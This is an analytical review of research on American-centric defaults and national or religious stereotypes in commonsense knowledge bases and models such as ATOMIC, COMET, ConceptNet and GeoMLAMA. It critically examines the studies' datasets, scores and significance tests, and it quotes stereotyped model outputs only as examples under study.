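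ATOMIC's knowledge can still be useful far from where it was collected. Bauer and colleagues trained a program to identify the values expressed in interviews from Ugandan villages, then added descriptions of people from ATOMIC to its input. Average accuracy rose from 83.7% to 86.1%. On values rooted in social norms and religion, where American knowledge might seem least helpful, it rose from 84.6% to 89.4%. The same method added less than one point to the score of a program that detected emotions in tweets about American hurricanes. Bauer and colleagues used ATOMIC directly, not COMET, and only its descriptions of PersonX, such as "kind" or "helpful", which probably apply across cultures better than practical details do.

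A mistaken inference could matter most in counselling. In *Knowledge Enhanced Reflection Generation for Counseling Dialogues* (2022), Shen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues describe a program that drafts "reflections", replies in which a counsellor puts into words what a client seems to mean. The program queries COMET with phrases from the conversation. For "lose weight", COMET returns the inference that one first has to eat less or eat healthier. They trained the program on 277 counselling sessions about changes in behaviour, such as giving up smoking. COMET's inferences improved the replies, both in automatic comparisons with counsellors' own replies and in human ratings. Inferences about causes and intentions helped most, and people's reasons for acting can differ between cultures.

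A related tool suggests empathetic replies for nurses and psychologists to send to patients they treat by text message. Kearns (2023) tested it in *Enhancing Empathy in Text-Based Teletherapy with Emotional State Inference* and points out that researchers had judged models' inferences about feelings against the opinions of third parties, not against what the person in the situation felt. A model can do well on such a test by reproducing "normative expectations" of how people feel. Someone who has finished a difficult task may feel guilty when everyone expects pride, and a therapist needs to know about the guilt. Kearns therefore collected 3,465 events from people's daily journals, along with their own descriptions of how they felt, which included 217 emotional states.

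The criticism applies to COMET's own scores. Of its nine relations, the one for PersonX's feelings scored highest under greedy decoding, with judges accepting 92.2% of the answers. By accepting an answer, judges were saying that the feeling seemed likely to them. Kearns is concerned with differences between individuals, but a judge's expectations could be even less accurate for someone from another culture. A judge who assumes that couples choose each other might expect a bride who has only just met the groom to be frightened, when she is looking forward to the wedding.

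Nobody appears to have measured whether errors like this harmed users. The counselling study assessed the quality of the replies. Kearns measured response times, the accuracy of empathetic replies and the tool's ease of use, and found that the tool made staff faster and more accurate. The patients in that trial were two scripted characters, so it could not have revealed harm to real patients. A direct test would compare sessions with and without COMET's inferences for clients from several cultures.

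## American customs as the default answer

The tests of GD-COMET measured how well a model handles local foods and festivals, but not how it answers when a question names no country. Measuring that requires questions whose correct answer differs between the United States and elsewhere. Palta and Rudinger wrote a set of such questions about food, called FORK, and tested it on seven English models released from 2018 to 2021. Newer models have learned far more about food. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), leading models answer 94–97% of standard multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 38–56% when they have to place a dish in its sub-region.

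### How crowdworkers turned ConceptNet into questions

Palta and Rudinger's models had all trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of 12,247 multiple-choice questions that people can answer from general knowledge. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, made it from ConceptNet in four steps:

1. They collected English triples, without classifications or loose links such as "related to", and grouped them in threes with the same head and relation. One group linked "river" with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".
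2. A Mechanical Turk worker who saw these words wrote three questions, one for each tail. The question for "bridge" asked where on a river someone can watch falling water without getting wet.
3. The worker added two more wrong answers to each question, one from ConceptNet and one of their own. With the other two tails, that made five options.
4. Two other workers tried each question, and the researchers kept it if at least one of them chose the intended answer.

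A question-answering model scores each option and picks the one with the highest score. Training raises the score of the option the worker had in mind, so the model's answers come to match the workers', as COMET's do. The best model in 2018, BERT-large, answered 55.9% of new questions correctly, compared with 88.9% for people and 20% for guessing.

Talmor and colleagues don't say where the workers lived. Ten of the 122 people who wrote questions produced more than 85% of them, so the set largely reflects the surroundings of very few people. Some of the published examples are plainly American. In one, a person buying pork chops at a corner shop may be in Iowa, and in another, a lizard is likely to be in west Texas. Talmor and colleagues list the Iowa question among BERT-large's difficulties, but only because "town" was also an option and the right answer was more specific.

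The English-only rule also removed alternatives. Shwartz notes in *Good Night at 4 pm?!* (2022) that ConceptNet's English entry for breakfast mentions pancakes, while its Chinese entry mentions noodles. A worker writing a question about breakfast would have seen only the English entry. But much of CommonsenseQA has little to do with custom. In a sample of 100 questions, 15% required knowledge of a social convention, and 41% required knowledge of where things are.

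### Three ways to ask about soup

FORK has 184 questions with two options each, one that fits the United States and one that fits another country. Palta wrote them by hand, using web searches, blogs and travel guides. The questions cover tipping, what people eat with and other food customs.

| Type | Soup example | US questions | Questions on other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | When does one drink soup during a meal? | 31 | 0 |
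| Implicit | When does one drink Cantonese seafood soup? | 14 | 56 |
| Explicit | When does one drink soup in China (or in the United States)? | 13 | 70 |

An underspecified question has no single right answer, so Palta and Rudinger counted how often a model chose the American answer. They measured accuracy on implicit and explicit questions. Of the 126 questions about other countries, 66 are about China, 28 about Japan and 17 about India.

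The clue in an implicit question can be weak. *CookingSense* (2024) quotes one in which a man in a restaurant orders sweet and sour pork, puts some in his bowl and reaches for something. The intended answer is presumably chopsticks, but the dish is also standard in American Chinese restaurants, where many customers use a fork.

### Why a score below 50% shows a preference

The table gives percentages for models from three families, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. "Base" and "large" refer to model size, and DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT.

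| Model | Underspecified: chose US answer | Implicit: US | Implicit: other | Explicit: US | Explicit: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 71 | 50 | 54 | 69 | 39 |
| BERT-large | 84 | 71 | 27 | 92 | 34 |
| RoBERTa-base | 55 | 64 | 48 | 38 | 64 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90 | 79 | 30 | 100 | 23 |
| DistilBERT | 48 | 29 | 54 | 69 | 54 |
| DeBERTa-base | 71 | 43 | 48 | 77 | 61 |
| DeBERTa-large | 71 | 64 | 50 | 77 | 60 |

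RoBERTa-large had the strongest American default. It chose the US answer to 90.32% of the underspecified questions (28 of 31). When questions named a country, it correctly answered all of those about the United States but only 22.85% of those about other countries (16 of 70).

A gap of that kind could simply mean that the model knows more about America. But ignorance alone can't push a score below half when there are only two options. Let k be the share of questions on which the model knows the local custom, and g the chance that it picks the local answer when it doesn't know. Then

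accuracy = k + (1 − k) × g

A model that has learned none of the local customs and guesses evenly has k = 0 and g = 0.5, and scores 50%. Learning any of the customs raises the score. RoBERTa-large scores 22.85%, so g can be at most 0.23, and the model must choose the American answer at least 77% of the time when it hasn't learned the local custom. If it had learned the local custom for a tenth of the questions, that figure would be 86%.

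Random guessing between two answers would get 16 or fewer of 70 questions right about three times in a million. That figure overstates the evidence against chance, because Palta reused templates and changed only the dish, city or country. A model that fails on one template will get a whole batch of questions wrong.

BERT-large and BERT-base also scored well below half on explicit questions about other countries. The two DeBERTa models chose the American answer to 71% of the underspecified questions, but when a question named another country, they gave that country's answer about 60% of the time. Their default was partly a guess about an unstated setting, which a user could correct by naming the country. Naming the country helped much less with RoBERTa-large, which still gave the American answer to 77% of such questions.

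Average accuracy on explicit questions also varied by country: 75% for the United States, 62% for India, 51% for Japan and 37% for China. BERT-large answered only two of the 25 explicit questions about China correctly but eight of the 11 about India. On these questions, the American default was therefore strongest against Chinese customs. Palta and Rudinger don't break the results down by topic, so it's unclear whether cutlery or tipping caused more of the errors. The distinction matters because Europeans also eat with forks, whereas a preference for tipping would be more specifically American.

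### The exceptions and the significance tests

DistilBERT chose the American answer to 15 of the 31 underspecified questions and another answer to the other 16. RoBERTa-base chose the American answer 17 times. Neither result differs reliably from chance. RoBERTa-base did better on explicit questions about other countries than on those about the United States, where it answered five of only 13 correctly. On implicit questions, three of the seven models scored lower for the United States, by margins ranging from slight to clear.

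Palta and Rudinger tested the underspecified results with a binomial test, which gives the probability that guessing with equal odds would produce a count this lopsided. The results for five of the seven models were significant at the usual 5% threshold. They used a chi-squared test for the other questions and reported significant results for five models on implicit questions and all seven on explicit ones.

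The published accuracies don't support all of these. An ordinary chi-squared comparison of accuracy on US and other questions gives a significant gap on implicit questions only for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and on explicit questions only for those two and BERT-base. Palta and Rudinger don't specify which counts they compared, so they may have run a different test. In any case, a significant result for RoBERTa-base on explicit questions would count against an American bias. The evidence is good that five models default to American customs when a question names no country, and that two or three still do when it names another country.

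*CookingSense* later used FORK to test another model, Flan-T5, which could look up statements in a database before answering. Flan-T5 scored 40% with the food statements in CANDLE, the collection behind GD-COMET, and 59% with a database of food chemistry. Guessing between the two real options would score about 50%. Both scores cover all 184 questions, and a model that always gave the American answer would do well on some and badly on others, so the scores are weak evidence of whether Flan-T5 defaults to American customs.

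### Whose custom counts as India's

People from the same country don't always agree on the answers to a test of this kind. Palta and Rudinger asked two people each from the United States, China and India to check the questions. The Americans agreed with each other on every question. The Chinese checkers agreed on 97% of them, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.93, though they noted that some customs were followed in other parts of China but not in their own. The Indian checkers disagreed about tipping, and their kappa was only 0.52.

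Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) examined such differences more thoroughly in *Common to Whom?*. They asked 25 people, five from each of five Indian regions, 611 questions about everyday life, and accepted an answer for a region if at least four of its five participants gave it. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, and the five answers were the same for only 52 of them (39.4%). For example, when asked when shops most often offer discounts, people in the north, west and centre named Diwali, and people in the east named Durga Puja.

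Strict matching counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different fabrics for a celebration, and with five people per region, some of the variation must also be personal. Still, a model's answer about tipping in India may be marked wrong but be right for part of the country. This weakens FORK's Indian results more than its main finding, which rests mostly on questions about China.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

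Palta and Rudinger think the likeliest source of the American default is pretraining text produced in the United States. This is plausible, especially for the RoBERTa models, which were pretrained on the same text as BART, the base of the later COMET. But all seven models had also been fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA, which can have an American place such as Iowa as the correct answer, and nobody tested them on FORK without that training. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the crowdworkers' questions. To do that, researchers could fine-tune one of the models again on a similar dataset written by workers in India and compare the answers.

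Differences between the models suggest that the data aren't the whole explanation. RoBERTa-base chose the American answer to 55% of the underspecified questions and RoBERTa-large to 90%, although both were trained on the same text and questions. BERT-large also chose it more often than BERT-base, while the two DeBERTa sizes tied. A larger model may learn the most common custom more thoroughly. The difference may also be partly due to chance, but Palta and Rudinger don't report how much the results vary when the same model is retrained.

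### When night begins

A default can also be the meaning of an ordinary word. Shwartz, who later co-wrote *GD-COMET*, asked Mechanical Turk workers in four countries when morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night begin and end. She collected the answers in October, so they can be compared with that month's sunset times in the four capitals.

| Country | Workers | Average start of night | Average sunset |
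|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 6:59 pm | 6:30 pm |
| Italy | 58 | 6:22 pm | 6:30 pm |
| India | 100 | 4:49 pm | 5:52 pm |
| Brazil | 91 | 3:16 pm | not given |

The countries largely agreed about morning and noon. The early Brazilian night comes at least partly from translation, because Portuguese uses one word, *noite*, for both evening and night. India's average is an hour before sunset, which is implausible for most people there. A few answers after midnight might have pulled it down, so the exact times are less reliable than the general finding that answers vary.

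The time at which people say "good night" on Twitter also varies by country. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2018), in *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter*, found that the average was 19:49 in Britain, 21:10 in Canada, and after midnight in some southern European countries. However, people say "good night" when they go to bed or leave, which may not be when they think night begins.

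Shwartz then tried to recover the workers' hours automatically. One method counted the clock times that appear near each word in Wikipedia. For English, it assigned 84.3% of the minutes of the day to a word the American workers would also have used. Two other methods had a multilingual version of BERT fill in the missing hour in sentences such as "It happened in the evening, at ___". They reached 63.3% and 49.2% for English, but one reached 95.5% for Portuguese.

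She handled each language separately and compared the English results only with answers from the United States, so the study doesn't test whether a model applies American hours to other countries. A model could still make that mistake. About a quarter of the Indian workers gave English as their native language, and a model that learns a single meaning for "evening" from English text can't suit both them and the Americans unless it accounts for location.

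### A test that found no American default

Yin, Bansal and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion from Palta and Rudinger in *GeoMLAMA*. They tested 11 multilingual models on customs and rules in the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya. The models had to fill in a blank from a short list, as in "In traditional Kenyan weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually ___". The 3,125 prompts, written in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili, cover 16 subjects, including staple foods, funerals, traffic rules and units of measurement.

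To see whether the models default to one country's customs, the researchers removed the country from the prompts and checked whose customs the answers matched. With English prompts, the answers of seven models matched India's customs 51% of the time on average, China's and Kenya's 47%, and Iran's and the United States' 39%. Readers can't check this result for the other four models because their published figures without a country are identical to those with one, presumably by mistake.

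Several differences from FORK could explain the disagreement. These models had learned from text in many languages and had not been fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA. If that fine-tuning caused much of the American default in FORK, the default should be missing here, but too many other things differ for the comparison to show whether it did. The subjects also matter, because the United States is unusual in its units of measurement and date format. A model that gives the world's most common answer will often miss the American one.

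Reporting bias can also favour foreign customs. Yin and colleagues found "staple food" near "rice" 1,040 times in English Wikipedia and near "bread" 33 times. People seldom call their own bread a staple food, so a model asked about a "staple food" will tend to answer with rice. Asked about paying in a restaurant, the same model might still mention a tip. The default therefore depends on the wording of the question as well as the model.

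When the prompts did name a country, models often did better in a language other than that country's own. All 11 models did best on questions about the United States when asked in Persian. English was most often the best language for China and India, and Iran was the only country whose main language was most often the best.

Yin and colleagues attribute this to reporting bias too, but their evidence is weak. "Rice", "staple food" and "China" appear together 25 times in English Wikipedia and three times in Chinese Wikipedia, but the English edition has 7.6 times as many sentences, so the rates per sentence are almost equal. They offer no counts from Persian text.

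The scoring method may account for some of the pattern. To keep common words from winning automatically, Yin and colleagues scored each answer by how much the country's name raised its probability:

score = log P(answer | prompt with country) − log P(answer | prompt without country)

This penalizes a default answer even when it is right. Suppose a model gives "white" a probability of 0.60 for wedding dresses in general and 0.62 for American ones, and gives "red" 0.20 and 0.25. The scores are 0.03 for white and 0.22 for red, so the method records "red" as the model's answer, although the model gives white more than twice the probability of red. Something similar may have happened with the model mT5-base. Its answers to English prompts fitted American customs 50% of the time when the prompt named no country. With the country named and the subtraction applied, the figure fell to 19%, below the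 roughly 24% expected from guessing.

GPT-3, which answered direct questions without this adjustment, did best in English for all five countries. Its English answers were right 69% of the time for the United States and 55% to 66% for the others, while none of its Swahili answers were right. Persian's advantage therefore seems limited to particular models and a particular scoring method.

Later work found a more intuitive effect of language. In *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues asked models in Russian and Ukrainian where dishes come from, and the models too often named countries linked to the language of the question. If English works the same way, a question in English would push a model towards English-speaking countries even when the question mentions no place.

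## Stereotyped statements about nations and religions

A model can describe a people unfavourably, which is a separate problem from getting their customs wrong, as when it answers a question about China with an American custom. It might contain little information about Nigeria but describe Nigerians kindly, or contain many facts about Mexico and still associate Mexicans with poverty. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that COMET's answers to what "mexican" causes included "poverty", and its answers for "muslim" included "terrorism".

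Stereotyped statements about nations and religions can cause representational harm. Mehrabi and colleagues take this term from earlier writers, who apply it to systems that "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". The harm includes stereotyping a group, insulting it or leaving it out. Mehrabi and colleagues also include flattering generalizations, such as "British people are brilliant", because these too attribute one trait to everybody in a group.

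### Sentiment and regard

Mehrabi and colleagues had too many statements to read, so they used two automatic measures, sentiment and regard. Sentiment is how positive or negative a sentence's language is overall. Regard, which Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, is how favourably a sentence presents a particular person or group. In one example from that paper, XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. The sentiment is positive because of "happy", but the regard for XYZ is negative. In another, XYZ, known for his kindness, has died, so the sentiment is negative but the regard for him is positive.

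The sentiment tool was VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built from a list of scored words and five rules about grammar and emphasis. It misses insults phrased in neutral language. Its scores correlated with people's ratings of regard at 0.69 for sentences about how others see someone, but only at 0.54 for sentences about someone's job.

The regard tool was a version of BERT that Sheng and colleagues had trained on 212 sentences. GPT-2 generated these sentences from prompts about women and men, Black and white people, and gay and straight people. The tool labelled 79% of 30 new sentences correctly. None of the prompts named a nationality or a religion, so Mehrabi and colleagues were using the tool on subjects it had not been trained on.

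### Counting stereotypes in ConceptNet

Mehrabi and colleagues tested 329 words in four categories: origin (nationalities, countries and ethnic groups), religion, gender and profession. They took most of the words from StereoSet, an existing test for stereotypes. They applied the measures to ConceptNet and to GenericsKB, a collection of general statements from public websites, in four steps:

1. They collected every statement about one of the words, which gave more than 100,000 triples from ConceptNet and about 30,000 sentences from GenericsKB.
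2. They turned each triple into a sentence. For example, (American, IsA, citizen of America) became "American is a citizen of America".
3. They hid the group's name, so that the tools couldn't react to a word like "Muslim" itself.
4. Each tool labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral.

For each word t, they then calculated what they call overgeneralization:

O⁻(t) = 100 × (negative statements about t) / (all statements about t)

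The positive version, O⁺(t), counts positive statements instead. Disparity is the variance of these percentages across words, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If three nationalities had negative shares of 2%, 3% and 10%, the mean would be 5% and the variance (9 + 4 + 25) / 3, or about 12.7. If all three had 10%, the variance would be zero even though two would be worse off, so low disparity alone doesn't mean a resource treats people well.

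| Resource | Positive or negative sentiment | Positive or negative regard | Variance of negative regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 4.5% | 3.4% | 8.74 |
| GenericsKB | 36.5% | 38.6% | 238 |

The share of statements about a word that expressed negative regard had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across words in ConceptNet and 15 in GenericsKB. The highest share for any word was 17% in ConceptNet and 100% in GenericsKB. Some words had thousands of statements and others hardly any, so the 100% may come from very few statements.

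Statements about religion were among the most lopsided. Mehrabi and colleagues single out "muslim" for its high share of negative sentiment. "Sharia" had mostly negative associations in both ConceptNet and GenericsKB, while "christian" had both positive and negative ones. In one ConceptNet triple, a church is used for brainwashing, and in another, Greece is a place to find corrupt politicians. A sentence in GenericsKB describes Chinese people as very reclusive.

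### What the 38.6% describes

The study became known for the larger claim of "bias in up to 38.6% of 'facts' used by AI", which appeared in the headline of *‘That’s Just Common Sense’* (Gruet, 2022), an article from the researchers' own university. The regard tool labelled that share of the GenericsKB sentences about the 329 words as either positive or negative. The figure therefore combines praise with insults, and it covers professions and genders as well as nations and religions. It does not describe ConceptNet, ATOMIC or COMET.

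The article later gives the corresponding figure for ConceptNet, 3.4%, but it applies only to statements about these words. The roughly 3,600 triples behind that figure make up about 0.1% of ConceptNet's English triples, most of which don't concern people.

The tools also made many mistakes. Mehrabi and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label about 1,000 ConceptNet triples and 500 GenericsKB sentences as prejudiced, favourable or neutral. The regard tool's labels matched theirs on 75.4% of the ConceptNet sample and 60.9% of the GenericsKB sample.

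Its errors were mostly false alarms about prejudice. In the GenericsKB sample, it found 81% of the sentences that people considered prejudiced, but people agreed with only 33% of its negative labels. It therefore flagged about 2.4 times as many sentences as prejudiced as people did (0.81 / 0.33). In ConceptNet, the regard tool flagged about twice as many as people did, and VADER about half as many. The workers agreed with each other only moderately, with kappas of 0.50 for GenericsKB and 0.38 for ConceptNet.

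The results for "british" show how a false alarm can arise. Mehrabi and colleagues describe "extreme overgeneralization" towards the word, and Gruet lists British people among the groups that suffer discrimination. But the phrases behind the negative labels include the expression "barking mad", the criminal offence "actual bodily harm", the court order "antisocial behaviour order" and the hospital department "accident and emergency". These phrases don't describe British people. ConceptNet probably connects them to "british" because Wiktionary, its largest source, marks them as British usage.

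### Stereotypes in COMET's outputs

Mehrabi and colleagues next tested a version of COMET trained on ConceptNet. They collected ten answers per relation for each of the 329 words, across 34 relations, which gave about 112,000 statements in total. The regard tool labelled 21.8% of them positive or negative, compared with 4.0% for ConceptNet when every word counts equally. Among COMET's statements about religion, the share was 31.2%, compared with 10.0% in ConceptNet, and about 25% were negative. COMET's answers for "filipino" included an association with terrorism.

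One of the researchers told Gruet that the model amplifies the bias in its data. The percentages are consistent with that, but the comparison between COMET and ConceptNet is uneven. COMET had to generate statements ten times about what every group causes and what it is capable of, whereas ConceptNet consists largely of vocabulary, and nobody had to supply a triple about what Filipinos cause. COMET also learned from only 100,000 ConceptNet triples, which may have been more or less biased than the rest. A fairer test would compare the two one relation at a time.

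The ATOMIC version of COMET also produces stereotypes. In *Analyzing Stereotypes in Generative Text Inference Tasks*, Sotnikova, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested it and two versions of GPT-2 trained on other inference datasets. They gave the models ordinary situations with a group's name in place of PersonX. In one example, a Cuban person needs help, and a model infers that the person then gets a job. One annotator saw a stereotype about Cubans and unemployment in this inference, but another did not.

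The researchers judged 1,281 inferences themselves. About 28% contained a stereotype they knew, and 59% were negative. The rates were similar for all three models, so ATOMIC doesn't appear to be an unusually prejudiced source. Inferences about religious groups were negative most often, at 63%.

A more revealing measure was the share of inferences based only on the group, regardless of the situation. This share was 14.2% for religious groups and 4.4% for gender. It was 23.5% for Filipinos and zero for Americans and French people. With about 20 inferences per group, though, the Filipino figure probably represents four statements out of 17.

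Stereotypes and ignorance can also coincide. The annotators' keywords for what the models associated with Cubans include "tacos", a Mexican food.

These errors can carry over into other programs. Mehrabi and colleagues tested a story generator that combines GPT-2 with knowledge from ConceptNet and ATOMIC. A prompt about people discussing "hindu" produced a story whose narrator tries to convince people that Hinduism is wrong and gets into a fight, while a prompt about a trip to Korea produced one in which the food was amazing.

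### What happened when researchers filtered the triples

To reduce the harm, Mehrabi and colleagues removed every training triple that either tool labelled positive or negative, then retrained COMET on the rest. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether about 1,000 statements from each version were neutral towards the group and whether they were valid commonsense. The table gives the percentages before and after filtering.

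| Category | Neutral | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 55.7 → 60.2 | 41.0 → 30.1 |
| Religion | 43.5 → 51.8 | 55.5 → 45.4 |
| Gender | 56.4 → 58.9 | 63.9 → 60.3 |
| Profession | 57.0 → 62.2 | 72.7 → 73.0 |
| All | 55.8 → 60.5 | 55.8 → 49.9 |

Filtering made the statements more neutral in every category, with the largest gain for religion. But the model became much less accurate about nations and religions, where accuracy was most needed. Even before filtering, workers accepted only 41% of its statements about nationalities and countries, compared with 73% of those about professions.

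Mehrabi and colleagues don't explain why the loss was so uneven. The filter may have removed true statements that contain a pleasant or unpleasant word, such as triples about a country's wars or famous beaches. Neutrality is also an imperfect goal, because a model can become more neutral by giving vague or meaningless answers.

The automatic scores hardly changed. Neutral regard rose from 78.2% to 78.6%, and neutral sentiment from 62.6% to 63.2%. Among the religion words, the disparity in neutral sentiment grew from 69 to 104, so the filter must have raised neutral sentiment more for some of these words than for others.

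### How much comes from the text and how much from the triples

In the human check, the regard tool alone found about 70% of the ConceptNet triples that people called prejudiced, so the filter should have removed most of them. If those triples were the main source of the stereotypes, filtering should have changed the model's output more than it did. The remaining stereotypes most likely come from GPT's pretraining text, which would fit the idea that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to express what it has already learned. But the tools' false alarms could also hide a real improvement, since filtering wouldn't remove harmless statements.

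Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) examined the question more directly in *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?*. They trained versions of COMET using different combinations of three language models, which differed in size and design, and two knowledge bases, which organize knowledge differently. Comparing versions that share a language model shows how much the knowledge base matters, and vice versa, apart from chance variation in training. They again measured sentiment and regard, and also looked for words that a model associated unusually often with one group.

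They found that larger models had more nuanced biases but were more biased than smaller ones in certain categories, such as the "utility of religions". That category presumably covers statements about what a religion or its institutions are for, like ConceptNet's triple about churches and brainwashing. They attribute this to the greater knowledge larger models gain in pretraining.

The paper's abstract doesn't say how much of the bias came from each source. There may be no single breakdown, because the sources can interact. A large model may already associate a religion with violence but express this only after training on triples about what things cause. The result for larger models does indicate that pretraining contributes and that a bigger model isn't automatically fairer.

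Stereotypes are easier to remove from a knowledge base than from a language model, because a developer can search ConceptNet for "muslim" and delete a triple but can't search a model's weights in the same way. A September 2026 survey, *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision*, still cites stereotyped ConceptNet triples, such as one describing doctors as male. It argues that by moving to large pretrained models, the field has replaced explicit, correctable bias with implicit bias that is harder to correct. Kraft and Soulier (2024) argue in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof* that connecting such a model to a knowledge base doesn't guarantee neutrality either.

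### Using ATOMIC to find attitudes in other data

Bauer and colleagues used ATOMIC to detect bias in other datasets. They define cultural bias as a positive or negative attitude towards a social structure, such as religion, family or government. They looked for such attitudes in interviews from Ugandan villages and tweets about American hurricanes.

They first grouped statements around the closest ATOMIC event, then removed one group from a program's training data and measured how well the program labelled new statements of the same kind. If accuracy fell more than it did after removing the same number of random statements, the event had influenced the program. The table gives the accuracy for the Ugandan interviews, where the program had to identify the value a speaker was expressing.

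| ATOMIC event | Value | All data | Without the group | Without random statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| offers ___ to the gods | social norms and religion | 66.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| reads the Bible | social norms and religion | 87.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| provides ___ to children | health and quality of life | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| protects ___ from the effects | status and identity | 71.4% | 57.1% | 42.9% |
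| sells ___ to the public | status and identity | 88.2% | 67.7% | 88.2% |

Bauer and colleagues conclude that the interviews favour Christianity and family, but the evidence is better for family. Removing the statements about reading the Bible lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones did, and a fall from 87.5% to 75% could reflect a change in just one statement out of eight. The clearest religious result concerns offerings to the gods, which are not obviously Christian.

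"Favour" can also mislead, because the interview labels name things that people value, and Bauer and colleagues treat all of them as positive. Their method shows which subjects help a program recognize a value, but it couldn't have found hostility to religion in these interviews.

The tweets do have negative labels, and in that data the method associated prayers with disapproval and remorse. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people mention religion in especially traumatic situations. A tweet offering prayers for hurricane victims is sad but not hostile to prayer, much as a sentence about a kind man's death has negative sentiment but shows positive regard for him.

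These attitudes come from the interviews and tweets, not from ATOMIC, and Bauer and colleagues warn against applying them to whole cultures. But ATOMIC, whose contents they describe as largely Western-centric, limits what the method can find. An important Ugandan custom couldn't appear in the results if ATOMIC had no matching event.

### Whose judgment the scores reflect

One objection to all these measurements is that the sentiment tools themselves learned from Western text. This applies more to the regard tool, which uses BERT, a model trained on English Wikipedia and BookCorpus before it was trained on GPT-2's sentences to classify regard. VADER's scores came from crowdworkers, as O'Connor (2020) notes in the lecture slides *Rules for sentiment classification*. They weren't learned from a body of text, but its word list could still reflect the raters' attitudes.

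Hiding the group's name prevents a tool from marking down a sentence just because it mentions Muslims, but the tool could still mark it down because of its other content, such as a statement that parents choose their children's spouses, which many people consider ordinary. Hiding the name can also conceal an insult, because the tool receives the same sentence whichever group it describes. "Drinks a lot of beer" may be harmless about Germans but offensive about observant Muslims.

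Human raters can disagree about what counts as a stereotype. Sotnikova and colleagues had two American annotators, one Russian and one Chinese. When they compared three ratings per example, all three agreed on whether there was a stereotype only 21.8% of the time. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report where their workers lived. *mCSQA* (2024), which introduces a multilingual commonsense test, notes that the line between common sense and bias differs between societies and changes over time.

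The objection most weakens overall percentages and rankings of groups with similar scores. It matters less when researchers compare two versions of COMET with the same tool, because much of the tool's bias will affect both. Readers can also recognize a statement such as "muslim causes terrorism" as prejudice without a sentiment score.

The choice of groups also affects the results. Of the ten religion words in the published list, six concern Islam, including "Jihad" and "Sharia", three concern Christianity and one is "Hindu". None concerns Judaism or Buddhism. Even accurate sentences about jihad often mention violence, so an average over these words partly reflects which words are on the list. Sotnikova and colleagues chose groups commonly stereotyped in the United States, and note that their study would probably miss stereotypes about Roma in Spain.

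## Whether large language models show the same bias

Programs that once needed COMET can now query a general large language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. These models learn from far more text than GPT-2 or BART did, in many languages, so they have probably encountered ugali and Durga Puja many times. Developers then train them on people's judgments through instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good replies, and preference training, which teaches the model to write more like the replies that raters chose over others.

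The extra text should fill many of COMET's gaps, but training on preferences could narrow the answers again. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites research in which averaging over people with different preferences produced models that treat all users alike. COMET had a similar problem with mixed groups of workers.

### GPT-3 in place of the crowdworkers

One project combined the two kinds of model. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, had GPT-3 write ATOMIC-style triples, a job that had belonged to Mechanical Turk workers:

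1. They chose 100 well-formed events from ATOMIC-2020 and showed GPT-3 ten at a time as the start of a numbered list. GPT-3 continued the lists and produced 165,000 different events.
2. For each event and each of seven relations, a smaller version of GPT-3 read some worked examples and wrote ten tails. Without duplicates, this made 6.46 million triples.
3. Mechanical Turk workers judged 10,000 of the triples. The researchers trained a "critic" on these judgments, a program that predicts whether a person would accept a triple.
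4. They discarded the triples that the critic rated lowest and trained GPT2-XL on the rest, which gave them a new COMET.

"Symbolic Knowledge Distillation" puts the cost of generating its triples with GPT-3 at about $6,000, compared with $40,000 for the 609,000 comparable triples in ATOMIC-2020. Judges accepted 86.8% of the ATOMIC-2020 triples and 78.5% of GPT-3's, rising to 96.4% for the 2.5 million GPT-3 triples that passed the strictest filter. They accepted 87.5% of the answers from the COMET model trained on GPT-3's triples, compared with 81.5% from the earlier COMET trained on ATOMIC-2020.

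This method removes one source of bias, because the answers no longer depend on what three workers thought of. West and colleagues also sampled GPT-3's words instead of always taking the most likely one, so less common customs could appear. But nearly all the content now came from GPT-3's pretraining text, so any Anglo-American slant in that text mattered more than before.

The names in the prompts may have added to the slant. GPT-3 wrote better tails when ordinary names replaced "PersonX", and one published prompt uses Devin, Sydney, Riley and Hunter, which suggest an English-speaking country.

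Crowdworkers also kept considerable influence through the critic. Judges could mark a triple "too unfamiliar to judge", but the critic's training counted this as a rejection. The published percentages imply that the strictest filter removed about 94% of the triples that judges rejected, 89% of those that at least one judge found too unfamiliar, and 52% of those that they accepted. Many of the unfamiliar triples may have been nonsense, and West and colleagues don't report how many concerned a particular culture. Their diversity measures compare wording and predictability, which don't show how many countries' customs the triples cover.

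### What models from 2023 could answer

In one of the first broad tests of general models, Shen and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4, GeoMLAMA's questions about five countries. Each question named the country. In English, GPT-4 answered 85% correctly for China, 81% for both the United States and India, 53% for Kenya and 44% for Iran. Guessing would give about 25%. GPT-4 was therefore weaker on Kenya and Iran, but not on all the non-Western countries tested.

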